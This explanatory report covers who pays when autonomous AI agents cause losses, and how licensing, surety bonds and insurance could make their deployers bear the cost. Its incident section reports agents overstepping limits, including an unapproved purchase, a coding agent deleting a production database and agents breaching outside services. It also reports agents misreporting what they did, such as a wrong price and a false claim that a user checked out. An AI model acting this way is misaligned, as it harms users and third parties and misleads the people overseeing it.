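# Licensing, bonding and insurance requirements for deployers of autonomous AI agents

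## AI agents in commerce and who pays when they fail

Before a firm may trade, a government may require it to obtain a license, post a bond (a third party's guarantee of its obligations), or buy insurance for harm it might cause. Building contractors, freight brokers and oil producers in the United States have been subject to such rules for decades. Now that AI agents buy, sell and pay on behalf of firms and people, some lawyers, economists and legislators propose similar rules for those who deploy them.

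An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, to pursue a goal with little human supervision. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. In November 2026, the company launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants, but a person must still approve each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects the approval requirement to disappear because an agent that needs approval every time saves its owner little more than a few clicks.

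AI agents fail partly because people cannot write down everything they want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an agent's instructions to a contract, which always leaves some situations out, and adds that even an agent's builders cannot be sure what it is optimizing.

Several parties have a stake in what an agent does. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work in their own business or personal affairs. The developer builds the model or the agent product, and often different companies build the two. The user gives the agent instructions, so someone who sends an agent to do their own shopping is both user and deployer. A counterparty chooses to deal with the agent or its deployer, while a third party is affected without having chosen to deal with either and may never have heard of them.

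### Where the losses fell

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that could only answer questions, which makes it a borderline agent at most. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveler could fly first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the refund. During the months of emails that followed, the airline offered him a $200 coupon.

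In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held the company responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt, the counterparty, would have borne the loss if the claim had been dropped. Most people probably would drop such a claim, because the ruling came fifteen months after the flights.

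In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post describes asking OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver. He gave it his logins for grocery services without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there, which it could then use. Operator found eggs at $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, switched to Instacart, and bought a dozen at $13.19 without asking permission. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported the price as $19.68. OpenAI conceded that it had fallen short of its own safeguards, which require a user's confirmation before any purchase. Instacart had filled the order it received. Fowler, who was both user and deployer, bore the loss unless he disputed the charge or OpenAI volunteered a refund.

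Newer agents still make this kind of mistake, and a user's approval does not always prevent it. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) describes an investor who received 72 eggs in November 2026, though eggs were not on his list. His agent had put four cartons in the cart. According to the agent's message, he had checked out himself.

A business loss in April 2026 involved a longer chain of companies. PocketOS, a startup whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings, had given a coding agent a task in a test environment. The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. It used an access token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, which erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token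 to manage web domains, and its founder, Jer Crane, complained that Railway had not warned that the same token could delete production data, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. The last remaining backup was three months old.

TechRound reported that rental staff could not find bookings for customers who came to collect their cars. Crane described 30 hours of chaos before the data was restored, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). It is unclear who should have paid for the disruption, because four companies had a part in it. PocketOS stored the token, Cursor's product used it, Anthropic's model generated the command, and Railway's system carried it out without a check. If nobody sues, each party bears its own losses: PocketOS its lost sign-ups and repair work, the rental firms (its counterparties) their disrupted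 days, and the drivers, who were third parties, their wasted time.

Sometimes the deployer pays the whole bill when an agent fails. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was reconciling accounts when it hit one corrupted value. It tried repeatedly to fix the value, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. No new law is needed to prevent bills like this. The company internalizes the cost, meaning that it counts the full expected harm in its own decisions, so it has every reason to install a spending limit. But the agent also disrupted live business transactions, and others may have borne part of that damage.

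AI agents can also harm outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by July 28 OpenAI had found four other services the agents had breached (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, and it has the money to compensate victims if a court orders it to. A small deployer might not have enough money to compensate the victims of similar breaches.

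### How the law assigns an agent's acts

The victim of a loss bears it unless they can show a legal reason for someone else to pay. For purchases and sales, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that most US states have adopted with small variations. New York has a separate act, as the law firm Proskauer explains. The model statute recognizes contracts between two parties' "electronic agents" "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did, in the wording of the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*. The Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* contains the same rule, along with one for contracts between a program and a person, and leaves the terms of the contract to the ordinary law that applies to it. So a deployer cannot escape a contract merely because only software took part. The rule does not settle whether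 the deployer may refuse a purchase that it never told the agent to make.

Agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, offers an answer by analogy. It distinguishes actual authority, which is what a business has allowed its representative to do, from apparent authority, which is what the business has led customers to believe the representative may do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to customer-service chatbots. A business that presents a chatbot as its official channel may have to honor the chatbot's promise, even one that breaks the business's internal rules, if a reasonable customer would have relied on it. A German court recently ruled similarly to the Canadian tribunal, holding two doctors responsible for false claims by their company's chatbot. It allowed an appeal because the question was new. DLA Piper (2026) knew of no similar US decision as of June.

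Negligence law covers harm whether or not the parties have a contract. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting damage. A third party injured by an agent would also have to show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it. That is hard to show when the deployer did nothing unusual and the agent did something nobody foresaw.

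Plaintiffs can instead sue the developer under product liability law, arguing that the agent had a defective design, lacked safeguards, or came without adequate warnings. Florida's attorney general has brought such a claim against OpenAI, according to a summary of advice from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit in PYMNTS, a payments trade publication. The same summary describes a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of personnel software. The court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted for the employers who used it, which could make Workday directly liable alongside them.

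The contract between a deployer and its developer often limits how much the deployer can recover after paying a victim. According to an insurance-industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026), standard vendor contracts cap damages at twelve months of fees. At $200 a month, the price of the subscription that included Operator, the cap would be $2,400, regardless of what the agent had done. The cap binds only the parties to the contract, so an outside victim could still sue the developer if the law gives that victim a claim.

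It can also be hard to prove what a customer authorized. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it, but buys one anyway. The retailer's records accurately show an order from the customer's account, and the agent provider's records accurately show the instruction not to buy. The bank may be in an even worse position because it can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, a problem that bankers discussed at an industry conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google's payment protocol attaches a signed record of what the user approved. Wagman objects that a signature proves authorization but not whether the agent understood what the user wanted.

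### What US courts and the administration had left open by late 2026

In August 2026, a federal appeals court came close to addressing who pays when an AI agent fails, but declined to decide it. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that shops inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. It won a preliminary injunction in March but lost it in the Ninth Circuit on August 4. The assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for that computer to carry out. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court reasoned that the customer had "accessed" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

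Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers against reading too much into the ruling, because the result could differ for an agent that has greater autonomy or contacts a website from the developer's own servers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents and expressly leaving tort claims open. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that if the developer did not act, its customers did, and Amazon could pursue them. Amazon asked the full court on August 18 to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

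The Trump administration changed course within weeks. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. On October 9 the president's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. By mid-November the task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least twelve months so that companies would report incidents more freely, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The advice dealt with action by federal agencies and did not change private victims' claims for damages, where few precedents establish whether the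 developer or the deployer owes the money.

### The instruments

A clear rule on liability helps a victim only if the liable party can pay. Moffatt collected from a large airline, but the same ruling against a two-person travel site with an empty bank account would have been worth little. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and it also has less reason to test its chatbot. The following instruments address this problem at different points.

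| Instrument | What is checked beforehand | Who pays the victim first | Who pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| License: permission without which the activity is illegal | Whatever the authority demands, such as skill, past conduct or finances | The deployer, if it can | The deployer; the victim bears any shortfall |
| Registration: a duty to appear on a list | Usually little beyond identity and contact details | As with a license | As with a license |
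| Certification: a mark of quality that a firm may do without | Whether the firm or product meets a standard | As with a license | As with a license |
| Surety bond: a surety company's guarantee to pay claimants if the deployer breaks a stated duty | Whether the deployer is likely to keep its duties and could repay the surety | The surety, up to the limit of the bond | The deployer, who must repay the surety |
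| Liability insurance: an insurer's promise to pay damages that the deployer owes | How likely claims are, and how large | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | The insurer, out of the premiums of all its customers, apart from any deductible |
| Deposit: the deployer's own money in someone else's hands | That the money is there | The holder of the deposit, out of that money | The deployer |

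A license, registration or certificate does not set aside money to pay claims. A legislature that wants to vet deployers and also secure a source of payment can require a bond or insurance policy as a condition of the license, as many states do for contractors.

Under either a bond or an insurance policy, a financial company pays the victim, but the deployer's obligations differ. The deployer must repay the surety in full for a claim on a bond, whereas after an insured claim it owes only the deductible, though its premium may rise. Both also depend on unsettled law, because an insurer covers damages that the deployer legally owes and a surety answers for the breach of a written duty. Wagman argues that once a rule assigns a risk to someone, insurers can price it. She suggests that the rule might assign each loss to the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will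 sometimes be the developer, whom a requirement on deployers alone would not cover.

All of these requirements cost money before any harm occurs, and fixed costs burden small firms most. A bank can easily afford a large deposit for its agents, but a lone programmer with a carefully made, useful product may have to stay out of the market, and customers would lose the benefit of that product. The choice among the requirements therefore depends on whether each would make deployers pay for their agents' failures, and on how many worthwhile deployers it would keep out.

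## Why a deployer with few assets takes too little care

A judgment-proof firm, one too poor to pay the damages it might owe, has less reason to prevent harm. Shavell (1986) modeled this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* using only four quantities, and economists still use the model.

A deployer spends x dollars a year on care, for example on testing its agent or paying someone to check large purchases. With probability p(x), the agent causes harm that costs its victims L dollars, and p(x) falls as x rises. The deployer has assets of A dollars. Somebody bears the harm whether or not the deployer pays for it, so the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

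x + p(x)·L

The deployer cannot lose more than it has, so it minimizes

x + p(x)·min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. For a deployer that could pay for the whole harm, the two expressions are identical. For a poorer one, the part of L above A drops out of the calculation. This version of the model assumes strict liability, meaning that the deployer owes damages whenever its agent does harm, careless or not. It also assumes that the deployer treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000.

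### A worked example

Suppose that L = $1,000,000 and p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/20,000). A deployer that spends nothing on care then has a 10 percent chance of causing the harm in a given year, and every $13,900 it spends halves that chance. More care is worthwhile for society as long as another dollar of it reduces expected harm (the probability of the harm times its size) by more than a dollar. An extra dollar reduces expected harm by p(x)·L/20,000, which equals one dollar when p(x) has fallen to 2 percent. Reaching that level costs 20,000·ln 5, or about $32,200, and leaves an expected harm of $20,000.

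A deployer with $400,000 makes the same calculation with its assets, A, in place of the loss, L. It stops spending on care once the chance of harm has fallen to 5 percent, which costs about $13,900. A deployer with $200,000 would stop at 10 percent, but the chance of harm starts there, so it spends nothing.

| Deployer's assets | Care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Deployer's own expected cost | Full social cost |
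|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | $32,200 | 2% | $20,000 | $52,200 | $52,200 |
| $400,000 | $13,900 | 5% | $50,000 | $33,900 | $63,900 |
| $200,000 | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

A deployer's own cost is what it spends on care plus the damages it can expect to pay, while the social cost is that spending plus all the expected harm. The social cost is highest when the deployer is poorest, even though the deployer's own cost is then lowest.

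The gap widens as a deployer grows without accumulating assets. If the $400,000 firm doubles its customers and one fault would harm them all, L rises to $2,000,000 and the best level of care to about $46,100. The firm still spends $13,900, because a fault would already have taken all its assets before it grew. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this pattern among companies that sell AI-generated legal help. Many are young and have little funding, yet they can serve thousands of users cheaply, and a systematic error could cause damage many times larger than their assets.

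The example does not subtract spending on care from the firm's assets, A. A victim cannot collect money the firm has already spent on testing, so care costs slightly less for a firm that would lose everything if the harm occurred. Accounting for this would raise the $400,000 firm's spending on care by about $300, and the $200,000 firm's from nothing to about $1,750. The correction matters less when the harm is rarer.

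The choice of liability rule matters more. Under negligence law, a deployer that takes due care owes nothing, even if its agent does harm. If courts set due care at $32,200, the $400,000 firm will spend that much, because its expected cost would otherwise be $33,900. Any firm with more than about $368,000 in assets would do the same, but the $200,000 firm would still spend less than due care requires. Shavell proves the general result that some firms take full care under negligence but would take too little under strict liability. This result requires courts to be able to tell how careful the deployer was. A firm that takes due care also pays nothing for the $20,000 of expected harm that remains.

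### Care and activity

A deployer can reduce harm by taking more care or by reducing its activity, for example by running fewer agents, taking fewer customers, or staying out of the business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates the difference with driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive.

Limited assets distort both decisions. The $200,000 deployer will start any venture worth more than $20,000 a year to it (before care and damages), even though the venture costs society $100,000. If it runs a booking agent worth $60,000, it gains $40,000 while society as a whole loses $40,000. That agent would be worth running with proper care, which would bring its full cost down to $52,200. An agent worth $45,000 would not be worth running, however careful the deployer was.

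A safety rule can more easily correct how much care a firm takes than whether it engages in a risky activity. Suppose a license required $32,200 of testing. With a 2 percent chance of losing its $200,000 in assets, the firm would face a total expected cost of $36,200, so it would still go ahead with the $45,000 venture. Shavell notes that a firm which only has to follow regulations does not pay for the harm that remains. The regulator must also know which precautions to require.

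### Asset rules and compulsory insurance

The simplest remedy is to admit only deployers with enough assets. If the law requires $1,000,000, every remaining deployer spends $32,200 on care, and the regulator never has to inspect an agent. But the rule also excludes a firm with $200,000 in assets whose service is worth $150,000 a year, which is $50,000 more than the harm it would cause even if the firm took no care.

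Shavell (2005) proves in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm, because a slightly lower requirement barely reduces care but admits some firms whose services are well worth having. If the requirement falls from $1,000,000 to $900,000, a firm with exactly $900,000 still spends about $30,100 on care, and the full social cost of its activity rises by only about $115. In his model, an asset requirement helps only if the average venture is worth less than the expected harm when nobody takes care, here $100,000. This assumes that poor firms have ideas as good as those of rich ones. If firms can raise more capital at modest cost, the best requirement is higher, since it forces fewer good firms to leave.

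Compulsory insurance can do better if the insurer can observe the deployer's level of care. Suppose the policy covers the full $1 million loss, and the premium equals the expected harm at the observed level of care. The deployer then minimizes x + p(x)·L, the full social cost. It spends $32,200 on care and $20,000 on the premium, which a firm with $200,000 can afford. At this total of $52,200, the $60,000 booking agent stays in business, now properly tested, and the $45,000 venture closes. A firm too poor to pay the premium in advance may be able to borrow against its expected profits.

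The law has to compel the $200,000 firm to buy insurance, because buying it would raise the firm's expected cost from $20,000 to $52,200. Most of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would never have borne. Shavell shows that in this setting the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement, but this result depends on the insurer observing the firm's care and pricing it correctly. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, doubted that insurers knew enough about AI to do this.

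Now suppose the insurer cannot observe care and charges everyone the same premium. A fully covered deployer gains nothing by being careful, so it spends nothing on care, and the insurer has to charge $100,000 to break even. The deployer now pays for the risk it creates, so only ventures worth more than $100,000 continue. This closes the bad $45,000 venture, but also the $60,000 one, which would have been worthwhile with care.

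Whether a flat premium is an improvement depends on the firm. The deployer with $200,000 in assets was already careless, so the premium cannot make it less careful, and it forces the deployer to give up ventures that cost more than they are worth. The deployer with $400,000 used to spend $13,900 on care. Once fully insured, it spends nothing on care, and the expected harm doubles from $50,000 to $100,000. This drop in care is known as moral hazard, and the Soviet Union barred liability insurance altogether, apparently for fear of it.

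Most of the statutes that Shavell examined let a firm count its own assets toward the requirement and insure only the rest. The $400,000 deployer then still loses everything it has left if its agent does harm. A flat premium of about $34,800 covers the shortfall, and the firm spends about $12,000 on care, which leaves an expected harm of $54,800. Care falls a little because the money spent on the premium is no longer at stake, but it falls much less than under full cover, which is a good reason to let deployers keep their own money at risk. A surety bond goes further by obliging the deployer to repay whatever the surety pays out.

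These results concern care that makes harm less likely. Other precautions, such as a spending limit or a backup that the agent cannot delete, make harm smaller. A judgment-proof deployer has even less reason to take these. If the $400,000 firm could cut the harm from $1,000,000 to $500,000, it would gain nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's model for this case and find that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy. Trout concludes from the two models that asset rules may work better where care affects the probability of harm, and insurance where care affects the size of the harm. Deployers of AI agents need both kinds of precaution, so neither model shows which rule would suit them.

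### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

A seller can lose money by being careless even if it never pays damages, because customers may refuse to pay full price for a risky service. Suppose that everyone the $200,000 deployer might harm is a customer. If the deployer takes no care, its customers can expect to lose $80,000 a year that it could never repay. If they know this, they will together pay $80,000 less for the service. Each dollar the deployer spends on care then reduces that discount. The discount and the deployer's expected damages add up to the full expected harm, p(x)·L, so it spends $32,200 on care even without an insurance rule. Shavell therefore thinks that asset and insurance requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its customers.

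This effect depends on how much customers can see. If they notice only half of the uncovered risk, the deployer spends about $22,000. If they cannot tell a tested agent from an untested one, the deployer cannot charge more for taking care and has no reason to pay for it. People who buy legal help from an AI service are often poor judges of legal advice, and the terms of service may limit what they can recover. Reputation can partly replace direct knowledge, though Trout reports that it works less well in markets with many competing firms. It will also do little to restrain a firm that can close and reopen under another name.

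People who are not a deployer's customers cannot respond to its carelessness by paying it less. The drivers who could not collect their rental cars after an agent deleted PocketOS's database had never chosen PocketOS, but the rental firms were its customers and could leave, and might do so if drivers complained. When a company's agent breaks into a stranger's computer, however, the victim buys nothing from the company. The case for compulsory cover is therefore strongest for harm to third parties, weaker for harm to customers who cannot judge the risk, and weakest for harm to customers who can.

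### Which deployers fit the model

The model treats the deployer's assets, A, as fixed, but a company can choose how much of its money a victim could collect. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically required no minimum capital to form a corporation. A company with millions could put its agent in a subsidiary that has $200,000. Its expected cost would fall from $52,200 to $20,000, and the expected harm would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. Courts sometimes hold the owners of such a subsidiary liable, and legislatures could require this more often.

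*How to Count AIs* (2026) nonetheless favors limited liability for AI agents. It proposes placing them in a new kind of company, the "A-corp", and suggests that it may eventually be wise to require this for every capable agent. A-corps would help victims find out whose agent harmed them, and limited liability would encourage people to use them instead of releasing agents anonymously. Owners could still be held liable under existing doctrines, and the proposal leaves open whether they should bear more of the liability. But unless the law also required capital or insurance, an A-corp with little money would have as weak an incentive to take care as any other shell company.

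Large companies have more to lose if an agent fails. In a Capgemini survey cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), only 2 percent of 1,500 organizations with revenue above $1 billion had fully scaled their use of AI agents, and trust in fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43 to 27 percent in a year. Firms that could pay for a failure would be expected to be this cautious, but doubts about whether agents worked would explain the results just as well. The survey dates from July 2025, when agents were much less capable.

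A small firm with good prospects may also be more careful than its bank balance suggests, because bankruptcy would cost its owners their future profits as well as their current assets. If the $200,000 deployer expects future profits worth another $200,000, it will act like the $400,000 firm and spend $13,900 on care. With enough future profit at stake, it may spend more than is best for society. Trout takes this argument from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who also found the reverse in struggling firms. When weak sales threaten a company more than lawsuits do, every dollar it spends on care makes bankruptcy more likely, and it may take even less care than the basic model predicts. A startup with six months of cash left probably belongs in this group.

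Having assets at stake does not help if the people in charge underestimate the risk. Suppose a founder with $1,000,000 believes that an untested agent has a 2 percent chance of causing the harm, when the true figure is 10 percent. That founder will spend nothing on care. An asset rule would not change this, because the founder already has the assets. An insurance premium might, because the founder would have to pay it before any harm occurs. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks insurers are generally better than managers at judging rare disasters. He adds that managers often leave within a few years and may not be there when the disaster comes. His view of insurers seems right for risks with a long record of claims, but AI agents have hardly any record.

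Faure and Li would require insurance only where an activity could do serious damage and the liable party might be unable to pay. They criticize European Parliament proposals that tied compulsory insurance to "high-risk" AI. Software that selects job applicants counted as high-risk in the EU's draft AI law, yet it is unlikely to bankrupt the employer that uses it. Even a robot waiter could leave a restaurant owing more than it owns if it burned several guests. Under Faure and Li's test, regulators would have to compare the possible harm with the deployer's assets, so the same agent might need insurance at a small firm but not at a bank.

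None of this helps when nobody sues. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those who are never held liable, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. In the example, a deployer with unlimited assets but only a one-in-five chance of having to pay for the harm would expect to pay $200,000 per failure, and so would spend nothing on care. Harm is especially likely to go unclaimed when it consists of small losses spread over many people, or when nobody can trace the agent to its deployer. Compulsory insurance would not restore the incentive to take care, because an insurer that expects few claims will charge a low premium.

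## How a surety bond works

A surety bond involves three parties. The bonded party owes a duty, such as finishing a building. The surety, usually an insurance company, guarantees that duty. The obligee, either the bonded party's customer or a state agency acting for the public, receives the guarantee. American sureties get about two-thirds of their premiums from construction, according to *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018), so a builder's bond is a good example.

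### From application to repayment

Suppose a small builder wants to renovate a federal office for $400,000. The Miller Act of 1935 requires the builder to provide two bonds, whose terms appear in the U.S. Code's *Bonds* (2023). A performance bond guarantees the government that the work will be finished, and a payment bond guarantees that workers, subcontractors and suppliers will be paid. The builder may also need a bid bond, which guarantees that it will sign the contract if it wins.

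The builder usually applies through a broker. The surety then underwrites the bond, assessing the risk to decide whether to issue it and at what price. It looks at the builder's finances, experience, management and other jobs in progress. GAO's *Small Business* (1995), a congressional agency's survey of small construction firms, found that 87 percent of those with recent bonds had provided personal financial statements and 78 percent had provided accounts reviewed by an accountant. According to the National Academies, underwriters are this thorough because they assume any bond could cost them the full value of the contract.

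The premium is usually between 0.5 and 3 percent of the contract price, or $2,000 to $12,000 in this example. The builder adds it to its bid, so a builder that sureties consider risky has to bid higher and wins less often.

Before issuing the bond, the surety has the builder sign an indemnity agreement promising to repay whatever the surety pays out. The builder's owners often have to sign too, which puts their own savings and homes at risk. A leaflet from the State of Nevada gives this as a reason contractors are more likely to finish bonded projects. About a quarter of the firms in GAO's survey also had to provide collateral, which frequently came from the owner's personal assets to avoid leaving the firm short of cash.

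During the job, the surety may ask for progress reports and payment records, and the builder and the government need its consent to change the contract. Some sureties also insist on controlling an escrow account or on a right to manage the job before anything has gone wrong.

If the builder walks off the site, the government makes a claim. The surety investigates whether the builder broke the contract and whether the government met its own obligations. If the claim is valid, the surety can lend the builder money to finish, hire a replacement, or pay the government up to the penal sum, the most it owes under the bond. On a federal performance bond, this is typically the whole contract price. The surety then tries to get its money back. According to the law firm Williams Kastner, the surety can use its contractual rights or subrogation, which lets it take over the rights of those it has paid.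 If the builder cannot repay, the surety seeks the money from the owners who signed.

A surety normally cannot cancel a performance bond halfway through a job, because the government would lose its guarantee just as trouble began. It can usually cancel a bond that runs from year to year by giving notice, often 30 days, but it remains liable for earlier breaches.

European governments often accept a bank's letter of credit instead of a surety bond. The bank pays on demand if the builder breaks the contract, but it first makes the builder pledge enough assets to cover the sum. Because the bank takes almost no risk, it has little reason to check whether the builder is competent. A builder with few assets cannot get a letter of credit, but a surety may back it based on its record.

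### Contract bonds and license bonds

The builder's bonds are contract bonds, which guarantee one particular job. The Miller Act sets the threshold for requiring them at $100,000, but the procurement rules (*28.102-1 General*) use $150,000. For jobs between $35,000 and $150,000, the contracting officer chooses among other ways to protect payment. The government did not raise the bond threshold in its October 2025 inflation adjustment, according to the Federal Register (2025), so the requirement will apply to smaller jobs as prices rise.

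A license bond guarantees that a firm will obey the statute governing its trade on every job it takes. California's Contractors State License Board (CSLB) requires one from every licensed contractor. Homeowners can claim on it for certain violations, and employees can claim for unpaid wages. When CSLB examined the bond in its *Senate Bill 610 (Glazer) Study* (2020), the amount was $15,000. A contractor could buy one instantly based on a credit score, without any check on whether they could build. It cost about $100 to $200 a year with good credit and as much as $1,300 with bad credit. The study warned consumers not to take the bond as a sign that a contractor was "creditworthy or competent".

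Sureties check applicants more closely for larger license bonds. When California's contractor license bond was $15,000, a surety company told the Contractors State License Board (CSLB) that a $25,000 bond would not require underwriting, but that a $45,000 bond would almost certainly bring much stricter checks. The bond is now $25,000, according to CSLB's *Bond Requirements*.

The board may also suspend a contractor who does not repay the surety. A contractor who wants a revoked license back must post an additional disciplinary bond for at least two years. The bond ranges from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how serious the violation was.

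### What the duty to repay changes

Suppose a state requires a $300,000 bond from a deployer with $200,000 in assets, whose customers would lose $300,000 if its agent failed. As in the earlier example, an untested agent has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, and every $13,900 spent on care halves that chance. If the deployer had to pay the full $300,000, it would spend about $8,100 on care and reduce the chance to 6.7 percent, but it spends nothing because it has only $200,000 to lose.

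The bond alone does not change this. If the agent fails, the surety pays the customers $300,000, recovers $200,000 from the deployer and loses the other $100,000. The customers are better off, but the deployer loses the same $200,000 it would have lost without a bond.

| Arrangement | Customers lose | Surety or insurer loses | Deployer loses | Founder loses | Spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
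| No bond | $100,000 | – | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Bond at a flat premium, only the deployer repays | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Same bond, founder must also repay | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $8,100 |
| Full insurance at a flat premium | $0 | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The result in the third row differs because the founder signed the indemnity agreement. The company's limited liability would normally protect the founder's savings, but the agreement makes the founder personally liable. A founder with $100,000 in savings now has the whole $300,000 at stake, between the company and the savings, and so has a reason to pay for testing.

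The premium can have the same effect if it depends on how careful the deployer is. Without any testing, the surety expects to lose $10,000 a year (10 percent of $100,000), so it must charge at least that much. If it charges only $6,700 when the deployer spends $8,100 on testing, the deployer saves $3,300 on the premium and about $6,600 in its own expected losses. The total saving of about $9,900 is more than the cost of testing, but without the discount the deployer would save less than it spent.

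Collateral from the company prevents it from spending that money or paying it out to its owners before a claim arrives. It doesn't increase the amount the company stands to lose, because a deployer that hands over $100,000 of its $200,000 already had that money at stake. Collateral from the founder's own savings puts new money at stake, like a personal indemnity.

The surety can also refuse to issue the bond. It has good reason to refuse a deployer that could repay only two-thirds of the bond, unless its founder personally guarantees repayment or the deployer accepts conditions such as a spending limit on the agent. Where the law requires a bond, a deployer that every surety refuses cannot operate. Refusal is the least precise of the surety's tools, and it will exclude some deployers that are careful but lack money.

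A surety bond's incentive to take care is limited by the penal sum and by what the owners can pay. If a failure would cause $1,000,000 of harm, the best amount to spend on care is $32,200, but a founder with a total of $300,000 at stake would spend only $8,100.

### What bonds did for public works

The best evidence on the effects of surety bonds comes from October 1, 2010, when the US government raised the Miller Act threshold from $100,000 to $150,000, so construction contracts between those amounts no longer needed bonds. *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022) used this change to study federal contracts from 2005 to 2015. It found that bonds improved performance on delays by 10.5 percent and on extra costs by 3.7 percent. After premiums, the savings came to about 4 percent of the federal construction budget, and 16 percent for mid-size projects.

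The same change also freed these contracts from much federal paperwork. According to the 2018 version of the study, Giuffrida and Rovigatti separated the two effects by comparing the construction contracts with contracts for other services, which lost the paperwork at the same threshold but had never needed bonds. The difference between how the two groups changed should show the effect of the bonds. They also used contracts just outside the $100,000 to $150,000 range as a comparison.

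In that version, losing the bonds worsened performance by 9 percent on time and 4.2 percent on cost, but losing the paperwork improved it by 7.2 and 5.3 percent. Builders that lost both did only 1.8 percent worse on time and 0.6 percent better on cost. Estimating the benefit of bonds therefore requires comparing builders with everyone else and assuming that less paperwork helped both groups about equally, which is plausible but hard to check.

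Bonds seem to have worked largely by changing which firms won contracts. Giuffrida and Rovigatti found evidence that weaker firms won more of the work when there were no sureties to screen bidders. Sureties may keep the default rate among federal builders below 1 percent by screening out the worst ones, so the low rate is weak evidence for the common complaint that bonds are a waste of money.

The surety industry advertises much larger effects. EY's *The economic value of surety bonds* (2025) summarizes a study that the Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA) paid for. SFAA's members write 98 percent of the country's surety and fidelity bonds, according to its *EY Report* (2022). The study reports that unbonded projects are more likely to default, "perhaps by as much as ten times". EY calculated what bonds would save if unbonded projects defaulted 2.5, 5 or 10 times as often, but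 it did not measure the actual difference in default rates.

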